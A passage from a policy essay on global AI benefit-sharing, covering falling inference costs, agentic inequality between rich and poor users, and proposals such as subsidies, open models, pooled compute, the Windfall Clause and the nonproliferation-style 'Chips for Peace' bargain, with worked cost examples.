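Gundlach and colleagues offer some reassurance. They looked separately at open-weight models, which leave little room for large markups because any company can host them, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. Better methods alone still cut the cost of reaching a given score each year to about a third of what it was the year before.

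Models with the same benchmark score are also not always equally useful. Developers often distil cheap models from larger ones, and according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, these distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so a model that matches o3 on them could still be much worse at understanding a farmer who speaks Yoruba.

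These worries are minor for a user with a simple question, because the price has fallen so far, but they matter more for agents. An agent can use ten to a hundred times as many tokens on a task as a chatbot, according to Business Standard's *Tokens to usage*, which is enough to cancel a tenfold fall in token prices. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) put the cost of Claude Fable 5.1 at $3.69 per benchmark task, about 9% of a month's GDP per head in Sierra Leone. It also described mid-range models with 90% of the ability at a sixth of the cost, which would be a sensible choice for many people.

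### When agents compete

It is harder to settle for 90% of a frontier model's ability when a rival has all of it. Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes caused by unequal access to agents. Some people will have better agents than others, with stronger reasoning or connections to more databases and payment systems. Some will also be able to run more agents at once, which is more like having a large staff than a better tool. Sharp and colleagues expect most people to get basic agents but inequality to persist in the most valuable uses.

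Cheaper AI would narrow some of these gaps and leave others unchanged. Suppose that a small farmer can afford one agent and a plantation can afford nine. Each agent gets a fertiliser quote from a different supplier, and quotes are spread evenly between $40 and $60 a bag. The lowest of *n* quotes is then 40 + 20 ÷ (*n* + 1) dollars on average, so the farmer pays $50 and the plantation $42. If the price of an agent fell by 90%, the same budgets would buy 10 and 90 agents, and the gap would shrink from $8 to about $1.60. Now suppose that the two also compete for a contract to supply a supermarket, with each agent drafting one bid and the best bid winning. If the agents are equally good and work independently, the farmer's chance of winning is her share of the bids, which is one in ten both before and after the price falls.

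Now the cost of running an agent falls to a tenth, and both sides run ten times as many.

| | Farmer | Plantation |
|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser price with 1 and 9 agents | $50.00 | $42.00 |
| Fertiliser price with 10 and 90 agents | $41.82 | $40.22 |
| Chance of the contract with 1 and 9 agents | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of the contract with 10 and 90 agents | 10% | 90% |

The farmer's disadvantage in buying fertiliser shrinks from $8.00 to $1.60 a bag, but her chance of winning the contract stays the same. In practice the plantation's lead might be smaller, because copies of one model tend to produce similar work. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding agents helped much less when the agents were alike.

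*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that weaker agents lose out when they negotiate with stronger ones. It leaves open whether this would be worse than the inequalities people already live with. A small farmer who sells to a large buyer today usually has nobody to check the contract or compare prices. Even a mediocre agent might get her a better deal than she gets now, although the buyer's agent would be stronger.

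### Costs that cheaper software leaves in place

As AI gets cheaper, it becomes a smaller part of what a service costs, so each further price cut helps less. If a clinic visit costs $10, of which AI is $1, a thirteenfold annual fall in the price of AI saves 92 cents in the first year and only 7 cents in the second. The remaining $9 pays for things like staff, tests and electricity, which software does not make cheaper.

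Some of these costs are enormous. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready* (Vota, 2026) puts the cost of affordable universal broadband in sub-Saharan Africa at $418 billion. Björkegren and colleagues report that only 6% of primary schools in Sierra Leone had electricity in 2020. Their teachers still managed to use AI, which supports the market argument, but a school that wants pupils to use it in class would need much more than one teacher's phone.

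Other costs are high because of how companies set prices. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, calls running a chatbot by text message technically simple but prohibitively expensive, because one text message can cost as much as 58,775 messages of similar size sent as mobile data. Making the AI free would not reduce that markup, but a regulator or a bulk deal with the phone company might.

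The claim that AI removes the barriers to its own use is partly true. A voice assistant helps people who cannot read, and a chatbot can explain how to use it. But people have to be online before a chatbot can teach them anything, and it has to understand their language. The Sierra Leonean study took place in English, which 95% of the surveyed teachers named as a main language at home. Teachers with a degree used the chatbot more than twice as much as the others, although so few teachers had degrees that the difference could be due to chance.

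Companies have the least financial incentive to serve languages whose speakers are few or poor. Gaurav Nayyar, a co-author of the World Bank's report, said that models trained from scratch on local languages now beat some other models in those languages, according to The National's *World Bank warns developing countries have narrow window to embrace AI* (2026). But he was discussing the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which can afford to train their own models, while speakers of a language like Ikposo can't count on a company finding it profitable to serve them.

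### Losing income before the gains arrive

Markets can spread the harm from AI as well as the benefits, and the harm may come first. A London company can replace a call centre in Manila with software because it already has reliable power, good data and skilled engineers in London. A clinic in rural Malawi can't benefit from the same software until those things exist in Malawi. Poor countries can therefore lose export work before they have what they need to get many of the gains.

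Losing factory work would be especially harmful to poor countries, because manufacturing has been their most reliable route to growth, according to Rethink Priorities' *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*. The Center for Global Development adds that these countries have weaker safety nets and less money for retraining. The World Bank notes that no established institution redistributes income between countries on a large scale.

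A defender of markets could reply that restricting AI in the Philippines would not save call-centre jobs there, since the software runs in London. That is correct, so these job losses are a poor argument against open access and a better one for sharing money.

### What public spending has to beat

The opposite view is that governments and donors should provide the missing complements. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) argues that AI's current path risks excluding billions of people. Economics gives some support for public funding. For example, a company that pays for a collection of Ikposo recordings cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it will probably spend too little on it.

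But governments can fail as well. In November 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* warned that high public debt across much of the developing world leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies. Governments often measure the full budgetary effect of these policies poorly. A tax holiday for a data centre, for example, costs the treasury money without appearing as spending. The think tank recommends improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use AI.

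This warning applies much more to national data centres than to training nurses. To use invented numbers, suppose a government spends $50 million on a data centre with 1,000 AI chips that last five years, and $3 million a year to run it. Averaged over the five years, the total is $13 million a year. If the chips are always busy, an hour on one chip costs about $1.50. If they are busy a fifth of the time, it costs about $7.40. If renting the same chip abroad costs $3 an hour, the government's chips must be busy about half the time to break even. Any country with few AI engineers and frequent power cuts runs a serious risk of leaving its chips idle until they are obsolete, though some governments may accept that risk in order to control their own chips.

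Slow procurement is also costly when prices fall this fast. A ministry that budgeted for a science tutor at o3's price in January 2025 and took 18 months to launch it would have set aside 30 cents for each question, when the price by launch was 0.04 cents. Sharp and colleagues add that a government that guarantees access through a single provider could lock itself in and weaken competition. It makes more sense to buy AI late and on short contracts, and to start early on work that takes years, such as patient records.

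Even a programme that works may be a poor use of money. The second trial at Penda Health estimated that AI prevented 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, though the plausible range included no effect. The model cost 4 cents per patient, or $8 for each failure prevented if the estimate is right. If software and staff added $1 per patient, each failure prevented would cost $208. A health ministry should ask whether spending $208 on drugs, test strips or nurses' time would prevent more than one failure.

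Cash is a good comparison for things people can buy for themselves. A farmer who receives $30 can spend it on a phone or on school fees. She usually knows which her family needs more, unless she has never seen what a phone could do for her. The comparison works poorly for a weather station or a power line, which no household can buy alone.

Electricity for clinics fares especially well under this scrutiny because it keeps vaccines cold and lights delivery rooms even if the chatbot doesn't help, whereas an AI data centre has no such second use. The money need not all be new. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* advises governments to move existing budgets, reform procurement and attract private finance. Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries totals about $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate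 Quality AI Products and Services*. Just 0.1% of that would exceed the $4.9 billion needed to provide every health facility with reliable power.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The simplest measure to watch is the share of internet users in low-income countries who use AI. In April 2025, only 0.7% used ChatGPT. If, in places with no public programme, that share rises towards the rate in rich countries as prices fall, the market argument will look much stronger. If prices keep falling but use stalls, or people try AI and then stop using it, as most of the Sierra Leonean teachers did, price was probably not the main obstacle.

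Trials that compare AI alone with AI plus training or equipment would be more informative than usage figures. If people with AI alone gain nearly as much, and the weaker ones among them gain too, donors should mostly not intervene. If those with support gain much more, that would justify paying for it, unless a third group given the same amount in cash did better still.

To assess competition between agents, Sharp and colleagues suggest measuring how free and premium agents perform against each other, and how many agents people run at different incomes and in different countries. If free agents get nearly as good a deal as premium ones, falling prices may be enough for small traders. But if free agents keep losing, a small trader could have a cheaper and better agent every year and still lose contracts to traders with premium ones.

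Wages and export orders are the last things to check. If call-centre work disappeared from Manila before clinics and farms elsewhere in the Philippines had gained much from AI, many people would be worse off even if adoption were very rapid, and the strongest case would be for sharing money.

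## Proposals to share models, computing power, skills and money

Even if AI keeps getting cheaper, someone has to pay for the nurses, recordings and power lines needed to use it, and poor countries may lose export income in the meantime. Each of the main benefit-sharing proposals would supply some of what is missing. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) offers four tests that suit all of them: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in the standards, and whether recipients end up with more capacity of their own. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot regard such help as a legal duty under the main UN treaty on economic and social rights, not charity, but a government that rejects this argument can still use the tests.

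### Lower prices for poorer users

Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business charge different prices in different countries to make money. In January 2025, no leading AI developer varied its subscription prices by country, according to Dennis and colleagues.

One likely reason is that each extra user uses chip time that an AI company must pay for. Suppose 10 people in a town would subscribe at $20 a month and 200 would subscribe at $3. If each subscriber costs the company $1 a month to serve, it earns $190 at the high price and $400 at the low one, so it should cut the price. If each costs $2.50, it earns $175 at the high price and $100 at the low one, so it should not. A donor could change that by paying the company 50 cents a month for each $3 subscriber. The company would then earn $200 at the low price, and the donor would bring in 190 more subscribers for $100 a month.

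Dennis and colleagues point out that customers in rich countries could use a virtual private network to get the lower price meant for poorer ones. Companies could also charge rich countries more, or let people bid for access above a low minimum. An auction would show what people can afford, but a nurse who wins one month and loses the next can't rely on the tool for her work.

Donors could instead pay the API bills of particular services, much as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, pays for vaccines in low-income countries. A service the size of Jacaranda's would cost about $1,900 a year to run on GPT-6 Luna, so supporting a thousand of them would cost about $1.9 million, but a bill that small would hold few of them back. The subsidy would matter more for a university that needs GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 100 times as much. The donor can also choose the supplier, and a donor government may well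 choose its own country's companies.

### Open models as public goods

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Published model weights fit this definition, but the chips that run them do not, because when one clinic buys an hour of chip time, another clinic can't use that hour.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a UN-backed body, certifies open software, data and content that meet a nine-part standard. Its paper *Democratizing AI systems as DPGs* argues for treating AI systems and open data in the same way. The alliance adapted the standard for AI in 2025, but hardly any AI systems have qualified. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report for the Asian Development Bank, examines why. The origin of a model's training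 data is often unclear, or the law prevents the data's owner from sharing it. A model's source code also reveals little about how the model will behave, and much of the harm arises only when someone uses it.

Stinckwich and colleagues interviewed experts and surveyed 37 people. Respondents in countries less prepared for AI cared relatively more about free access, local languages and training. The survey is too small to be conclusive, but this pattern is consistent with the view that openness alone leaves most obstacles in place. In the foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, distinguishes "open", which describes a system's licence, from "public good", which describes who benefits.

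The report recommends a plan for public-interest compute, training data in local languages, and people in each country who can test the models. It would also tie continued funding to reported results. This funding condition deserves more attention than the label, because a clinic needs someone to maintain its system for years, and the label shows only that the system met the standard when somebody checked it.

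The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) describes what a supported open model might look like. India would host multilingual models on its state supercomputers, give compute credits to developers in partner countries, and train those countries' officials. The proposal is inspired by India's public payment system, which made digital payments widely available. A partner country would get far more from this than from being able to download a model, though it would depend on India to keep the supercomputers running.

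The same proposal recommends patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together on easier terms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the technology-transfer rules in TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a model for sharing compute, algorithms and data. Patent pools have helped to spread life-saving medicines, which a drug factory can start making once it has a licence. But a country with a licence for an AI technique may have no chips to run it on and nobody to apply it, in which case the licence would mostly add formal access.

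### Shared chips and cloud credits

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "positive redistribution" for deliberately getting compute to countries that lack it.

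One way to share computing power is to copy CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, whose member states jointly pay for its machines. Suppose five countries each plan a data centre like the hypothetical one in the last section, with 1,000 chips at $13 million a year, and each would use it a fifth of the time. Five separate centres would cost $65 million a year in total, or about $7.40 for each hour of chip time used. If the countries shared 2,000 chips instead, the chips would be in use half the time and the same work would cost $26 million a year, or about $3 an hour.

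That is a large saving, but $3 was also the assumed price of renting a chip abroad. On these figures, a pool is worth building only if its members value control over the machines or can keep them busy more than half the time. Work such as training a speech model can fill idle hours at the weekend, but a clinic needs its questions answered promptly.

A pool also gives its members limited control. If the machines are in Nairobi, a Tanzanian ministry that uses them depends on Kenya's electricity and courts. Duke Deep Tech, reflecting on a panel about shared compute, argues that sharing can protect recipients' freedom to act only if the rules are transparent and legitimate. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) calls on the G7, a group of rich democracies, to provide enforceable guarantees of durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. These guarantees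 would have to bind the United States, the G7 member most able to break them. A US order in June led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism* proposes starting with a small coalition of middle powers that jointly own and govern their AI infrastructure. It suggests a 36-month plan and pilots in areas such as biosecurity monitoring and green energy trade. Such a coalition could start without waiting for the United States or China, but all other countries together have only about a tenth of the world's compute.

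The G20, which includes the United States, China and the European Union, covers at least 95% of global compute. T20 Brasil, a group of think tanks that advised the G20 under Brazil's presidency, called for a G20 agreement on governing compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Equitable Compute Cooperation and the Role of the G20* in September 2026. The timing was poor because the United States held the G20 presidency that year. In *The relevance of the G20 for a southern digital governance agenda*, Gurumurthy and Chami saw early signs that private-sector interests would crowd out development.

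With cloud credits, a donor or cloud company pays for time on existing machines, which requires no treaty. The credits can cover either bare computing power, which suits skilled engineers, or ready-made tools, which suit people who only want to build an application. Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) note in *Financing the AI Triad* that not every country needs its own hardware, and that owned machines are expensive to buy, hard to maintain and likely to stand idle. But cloud services need a good internet connection, and their bills can be unpredictable.

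Dennis and colleagues see the provider's ability to adjust or withdraw credits as needed as an advantage, but it is a drawback for the recipient. A startup that builds its service on free credits must pay full price when they run out, so many sensible people will not start, as with the free satellite time of Project SHARE. Effoduh and colleagues favour phased access to compute, which could let recipients pay a larger share of the bill as their income grows.

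Compute credits can also make donors look more generous than they are, because a company that gives away chip time worth $1 million at list price may be using machines that would otherwise have been idle. T20 South Africa's *Unlocking AI capacity in low and middle income countries* (2025) proposes that the G20 set common rules for valuing gifts of compute, data and experts' time. Such rules would at least let recipients compare these gifts with cash.

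### Engineers and recordings

Top researchers at leading AI companies can earn over $1 million a year, so poorer countries struggle to keep the people they train. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that training an engineer costs $20,000 and one in five stays. The country then spends $100,000 for each engineer it keeps. If spending another $20,000 on each graduate's research raised the share who stay to three in five, that figure would fall to about $67,000. A training scheme should therefore probably include jobs or laboratories.

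Effoduh and colleagues credit publicly funded scholarships with helping to make Montreal a centre of AI research. But Malawi, unlike Canada, cannot offer its graduates a rich-country salary at home. Some engineers who leave still pass on contacts and knowledge to colleagues in their home country.

Programmes like these mostly train people who build AI. The trials in Kenya suggest that people who use AI at work, such as Penda's clinical officers, need help too. Most of the proposals pay less attention to these users. Velasco and colleagues, for example, call human capital essential but leave it for a separate analysis.

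Data for neglected languages is easier to share, because every developer can use the same recordings. Masakhane, a group of African researchers, already pools datasets and models with little funding. Dennis and colleagues also discuss public data trusts, which would license data to AI companies and collect a percentage of the resulting revenue. A trust might work well for hospital records that drug companies want. It would do little for speakers of Ikposo, because data in their language would generate almost no revenue, and a donor would do better to pay for the recordings.

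Money may not be enough to persuade people to contribute data. Velasco and colleagues cite research on communities that lost their land under apartheid and hesitate to share farming data with outsiders, whatever the project is called. Such communities might agree more readily if they kept the data and could refuse particular uses.

A donor can also pay for the finished product. In Brazil's AI for the Amazon challenge, teams receive money only once their software detects illegal deforestation with a set accuracy. In an advance market commitment, a donor promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, if someone makes it to a set standard. For example, it could promise to pay for Yoruba speech recognition with an error rate below 10% on ordinary phone calls, where the Gates Foundation puts the best systems' error rate above 60%. The donor would pay nothing if everyone failed. But a small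 team in Ibadan would have to fund a year or two of work before it could claim the payment, so this method favours large companies unless it comes with grants.

### One resource at a time

Dennis and colleagues warn that giving a large amount of one resource alone may achieve little. A developer gets limited use from chips without data or skilled staff, or from data without chips. Velasco and colleagues likewise say that data, algorithms and compute are each necessary but not sufficient.

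Free compute may cover only a small part of a model's cost. Suppose a speech model for a small language needs 500 hours of transcribed recordings at $100 an hour, two engineers for a year at $30,000 each, and 2,000 hours of chip time at $3 an hour. The recordings cost $50,000, the engineers $60,000 and the chips $6,000, for a total of $116,000. A company that gives the team unlimited free compute covers about 5% of the total, and the model won't be built unless someone pays for the rest. For a team training a frontier model, compute would be a much larger share of the cost, so the same gift would matter far more.

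Despite this warning, a single resource can be useful to a country that already has most of what it needs. Free journals were especially useful to scientists in India and Brazil for this reason. Similarly, a country with many engineers and no chips could make excellent use of chips alone. A donor therefore has to find out what a country lacks before choosing what to send, though a donor with many chips will be tempted to skip this step.

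### Organisations that would supply several things

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it to people whom the market serves badly. They write that companies may not design models for these people's languages and circumstances, may charge too much, or may restrict deep access to protect their own secrets. The Collaborative would pool money from member states and development programmes, contract with leading developers, and work with local businesses, charities and governments.

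Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone". The Collaborative would therefore have to pay for education and infrastructure and support local businesses. They are unsure whether it would be an effective way to promote development. Its models could also be dangerous if misused, particularly if it tried to give a broad coalition the most capable systems, whether for defence or as a reward for safety commitments.

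Since 2023, training costs have risen sharply and the price of using models has fallen, which strengthens the case for buying models instead of building them. A Collaborative that trained its own models might have little money left for the deeper obstacles, while one that bought them could spend nearly all its budget on those obstacles. But it would remain a customer of the companies whose control some members want to escape.

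The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's December 2025 framework, by Adan and colleagues, combines three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also outlines what recipient states need in place to be ready. Making help conditional on readiness can stop a donor from sending equipment that nobody can use, but it can also direct most of the help to the countries that need it least, unless the programme pays for the others to become ready.

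Velasco and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that framework, explain how a fund could do this. Public grants and cheap loans would pay for the basics, such as data centres and university research. Private investors would join once projects had clear results or could earn money. A country would first write an investment case that covered data, algorithms and compute together. A board and independent experts would review it and approve the first funding, usually for 12 months. Further money would depend on results.

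They drew these ideas from nine existing funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund. Their rules for the fund include a 20% cap on any contributor's share of the votes, new contributions every three to five years, and a reserve large enough for 12 months of payments. They present these ideas as hypotheses, since nobody has yet shown which kinds of funding build AI capacity in poor countries, or in what order to invest. The voting cap could also reduce funding, because a government willing to supply half of the money might give much less if it had only a fifth of the votes.

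UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund for AI, a platform to coordinate funders, and a way to match in-kind donations with the countries that want them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh support more investment in such infrastructure because the conditions for benefiting from AI are so uneven.

### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, sharing money instead of technology. The schedule below is an invented example that uses a world output of $100 trillion to keep the sums simple.

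| Part of the company's annual profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to $500 billion (0.5% of world output) | 0% |
| From $500 billion to $1 trillion | 10% |
| Above $1 trillion (1% of world output) | 25% |

Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax. A company with profits of $400 billion would pay nothing. With $800 billion, it would pay $30 billion, which is 10% of $300 billion. With $2 trillion, it would pay $50 billion on the second band and $250 billion on the third, or $300 billion in all. Divided among the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, $30 billion is about $43 each and $300 billion is about $429.

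If the company's directors think there is a 1% chance of ever making $2 trillion in a year, an early promise would cost them an expected $3 billion for that year. They might accept this in return for a better public image. The same promise made after the profits arrived would cost $300 billion for certain, and shareholders would probably sue.

The design has gaps. Ten companies that each made $400 billion would earn $4 trillion between them and owe nothing. A company could also reinvest its profits, or the profits could go to its chip supplier instead, which is a good reason to include chipmakers, as Dennis and colleagues suggest. Competition might also keep profits low, and much of the gain would then go to people who buy AI. A country that used little AI would miss out on both the lower prices and the windfall.

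OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, in which investors' returns above a high limit would go to a non-profit. By January 2025 it was reportedly planning to abandon this to attract investors. Anthropic's legal form lets its directors weigh the public benefit against profit, but does not require them to give any profit away.

### Shares and taxes

A public fund could own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally, an idea that Dennis and colleagues discuss as a version of the "AI Growth Bond". The fund would grow as AI companies did, so it would have the most money to distribute when AI was disrupting the most jobs. For example, a fund might hold $500 million of AI shares for the Philippines. If AI replaced call centres and the shares tripled, the country would gain $1 billion to help offset lost wages. It would lose $250 million if AI fell short of expectations and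 the shares halved, but it would still have the call centres.

This is insurance, and it counts as sharing only if donors provide the money or the companies provide the shares. A fund that buys shares at the market price with the Philippines' own money transfers nothing to the country. Many growing companies pay no dividends, so the fund might have to sell some of its holdings each year.

*Predistribution over Redistribution* explores an alternative to the Windfall Clause. It draws on a reading of Rawls in which the state invests in everyone's skills from the start, instead of compensating people afterwards, so that they can take an active and independent part in economic life. Applied between countries, this approach would favour training over annual payments. But if AI came to do most work, skills would lose much of their value, and shares might be the only early investment that still provided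 a return.

Governments could also tax AI profits and spend the money on foreign aid. They already have the institutions to do it, but only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. T20 South Africa warns that value may flow from poorer countries that use AI to the richer ones that create it, and sets out principles for sharing it through taxes. A poorer country could tax its own purchases of foreign AI without relying on donors, but its clinics and businesses would pay some of the tax through higher prices.

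### Cash or capacity

Cash is arguably the most substantive thing to share, because recipients can spend it on whatever complement they lack. The rural midwife, for example, had test strips for 5 patients a day and transport for 2. With $100 a day in chatbot credit, she could still fully help only 2. If transport cost $10 a patient and strips $2, $100 a day in cash would let her help 10, since 8 more journeys and 5 more sets of strips would cost $90.

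Money can pay for transport only if somebody nearby has a vehicle for hire. Sen's objection to judging how well off people are by their goods applies to money as well, because the same $100 does less for a clinic half a day from a hospital than for one next door. Money also can't remove a restriction on formal access, so a well-funded hospital in Kinshasa could still be unable to open a Claude account. And households won't spend the money on weather stations.

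The usual criticism of cash is that it builds no capacity. Dennis and colleagues note that it may not help countries take part in developing AI. A country that spent the money on foreign subscriptions would be richer but just as dependent on foreign AI. This criticism is fair for payments to households but weaker for payments to a government, which could use the money to hire engineers or equip clinics. If the government built roads instead, the donor's complaint would be about the government's priorities.

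The best form of sharing therefore depends on what recipients have lost or what obstacle they face. If a call-centre worker in Manila has lost her job, cash replaces her income more directly than a free chatbot would. Where only collective spending can fix a shortage, money should go to whichever public body can fix it, with as few restrictions as the donor can accept. Giving the technology itself makes most sense where recipients cannot buy it at all, or where it costs the giver far less than it is worth to the recipients, as with published weights and datasets.

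### Cost, enforcement and weak institutions

All of this costs money that donors may not want to spend, although reliable power for every health facility would cost less than 1% of what the biggest American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. Dennis and colleagues also worry that moving chips and researchers away from leading developers could slow frontier development and delay benefits for everyone, including the recipients. The delay would probably be small. If a company's compute doubles every year, giving away 1% of it sets the company back by about five days (log₂(1 ÷ 0.99) × 365). A large transfer of compute would cause a longer delay, but few of the cheaper complements require one.

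Enforcement is a harder problem. No court can make a government keep its promises on aid, and poorer countries have seen enough broken ones to be sceptical. A company's promise can be a binding contract, but a farmer in Malawi is not a party to it and would struggle to sue in Delaware. The best protection is to hand over things that the giver cannot take back, such as downloaded weights, a published dataset, shares in an independent trust, or several years' money in advance. The drawback is that nobody can then withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, or recover money from a failed project.

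The last objection is that institutions in the recipient country may be weak, and officials may steal the money or give the chips to their friends. Donors can avoid a ministry by paying people directly, as the charity GiveDirectly does, but on a large scale this would let outsiders decide how a country's resources are distributed, and its clinics would still lack electricity. Velasco and colleagues suggest random forensic audits, protection for whistleblowers and payment in stages. These safeguards are sensible, but each takes up the time of officials who are already scarce. A fund meant to reach the weakest states should pay for the people who write the application and keep the accounts, and should accept that some projects will fail.

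### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who pays | Who decides | Obstacle it can remove | Main obstacles it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower prices or subsidies | Companies, richer customers or donors | Company or donor | Price of the model | Devices, power, language, skills |
| Supported open-weight models | Developers and public hosts | The host | Control by one provider | Devices, frontline skills |
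| Pooled compute | Member states | Members, especially the host | Scarce chips | Engineers, data |
| Cloud credits | Cloud companies or donors | The provider | Cost of chips | Engineers, data, security of supply |
| Training and jobs for engineers | Governments, donors or companies | Whoever runs the programme | Lack of people to build and adapt AI | Chips, frontline skills |
| Shared language data | Donors and volunteers | Whoever holds the data | Poor performance in a language | Devices, clinics that can act on advice |
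| Frontier AI Collaborative | Member states and development programmes | Its members | Price and unsuitable models | Power and clinics, unless it funds them too |
| Fund for data, algorithms and compute | Donors | Board with capped votes | Several technical shortages at once | Frontline skills |
| Windfall Clause | AI companies' shareholders | A trust or oversight body | Lack of money, after a windfall | Everything until then |
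| Shares in AI companies | Donors or companies | The fund's managers | Lost income, if AI companies prosper | Blocked services, public goods |
| Cash to households | Donors or companies | The recipient | Household poverty | Blocked services, public goods |

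## Proposals that offer access in exchange for restraint

Under several proposals, countries would receive some of AI's benefits in exchange for agreeing not to develop the most dangerous kinds of AI, or to do so only under shared safety rules. These terms are much more demanding than those of a donor who pays for nurses' training or Yoruba recordings and usually asks for little beyond proper accounts. The exchange gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay, but a government with its own AI ambitions will agree only if it expects to gain more from the deal than from carrying on alone.

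### The nuclear bargain

The usual model for these proposals is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they comply. Under Article IV, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. All parties also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

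Article IV mostly provides formal access. It requires no one to give a particular country a reactor and specifies no amount of money. Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, is more exact. Some engineers at the time hoped to use these explosions to dig canals and harbours. The article required the price to countries without nuclear weapons to be as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs. Under a similar rule for AI, poorer countries would pay for the computing used to produce each answer but not for training the model. Governments lost interest in digging with nuclear explosions, so the promise in Article V was never carried out.

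Much of the practical help comes from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which pays for training, equipment and expert advice. In 2024 it supported 151 countries and territories, including 36 of the least developed, according to the IAEA. Most of the work concerned health, food and farming. The programme's main fund had a target of €96 million that year and received 95% of it, IAEA records show. That averages about €600,000 per country or territory, not counting other donations. If a nuclear power station costs €5 billion, paying for one would take about 55 years of the fund's income. The agency's total revenue in 2024 was €724.1 million, according to its accounts.

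The programme's smaller projects are more realistic. *Agenda item 3* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) reports that 39 countries and territories in Asia and the Pacific took part in 2025, with 232 national projects, or about six each. In March 2026, Australia hosted a workshop that taught water managers from Pacific islands to study their groundwater by measuring isotopes, variants of the same chemical element. An island short of fresh water can use that skill much sooner than a right to build reactors. Still, the number of projects does not show how many people got cleaner water or better treatment.

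Developing countries say the funding is too small. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, noted that payments to the fund reached 99.6% of the target for 2025. But new resources for the programme as a whole fell, and the bloc does not consider the programme's funding "sufficient, assured and predictable". A fund can meet its target and still be too small if its members set the target low. The bloc also objects to relying on extra donations, which donors can stop at any time. The EU (2026) put its contributions for 2025, including those of its member states, at more than €26 million, so funding would fall considerably if a few European governments decided to stop giving.

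The agency's overall finances are in worse shape. The United States and China together account for 45% of its annual budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that it would not be able to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon. Both countries also lead in AI, so an AI agency that relied on their contributions could easily have the same problem.

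Even the formal side of the bargain is incomplete. The G-77 and China protest that some countries delay or refuse exports of equipment for the projects and restrict visas for experts and trainees from developing countries. Such visa restrictions can keep a technician from attending her training course even though her country has an inalienable right to nuclear energy.

It is hard to tell how much these benefits contributed to restraint. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, but many had other good reasons to do without nuclear weapons, such as their cost, the protection of an ally, or the hope that their neighbours would do the same. Restraint and reward are also less closely linked than the word "bargain" implies. Pakistan belongs to the IAEA but never signed the treaty, and the G-77 and China reject any conditions on technical cooperation, which they regard as the agency's main job,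 not a reward for restraint. Help given for peaceful use can also enable a country to develop nuclear explosives, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts this bargain to AI. Members would regulate their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes. Those that stood to gain most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. They would all work together to stop non-members from developing high-risk systems, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing. The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A country that broke the rules would risk losing access to frontier hardware and software.

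Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help in adapting models to local needs, chips reserved for their own users, training and infrastructure at home, and cash. O'Keefe wants them to lead in deciding what they are owed. This would be better than giving every country the same package of chatbot accounts. Malawi could ask for money to equip its clinics, for example, and Kenya for a model that understands spoken Swahili. But O'Keefe does not propose a budget, and acknowledges that arms-control bodies have often been short of money. China might also offer technology with fewer conditions.

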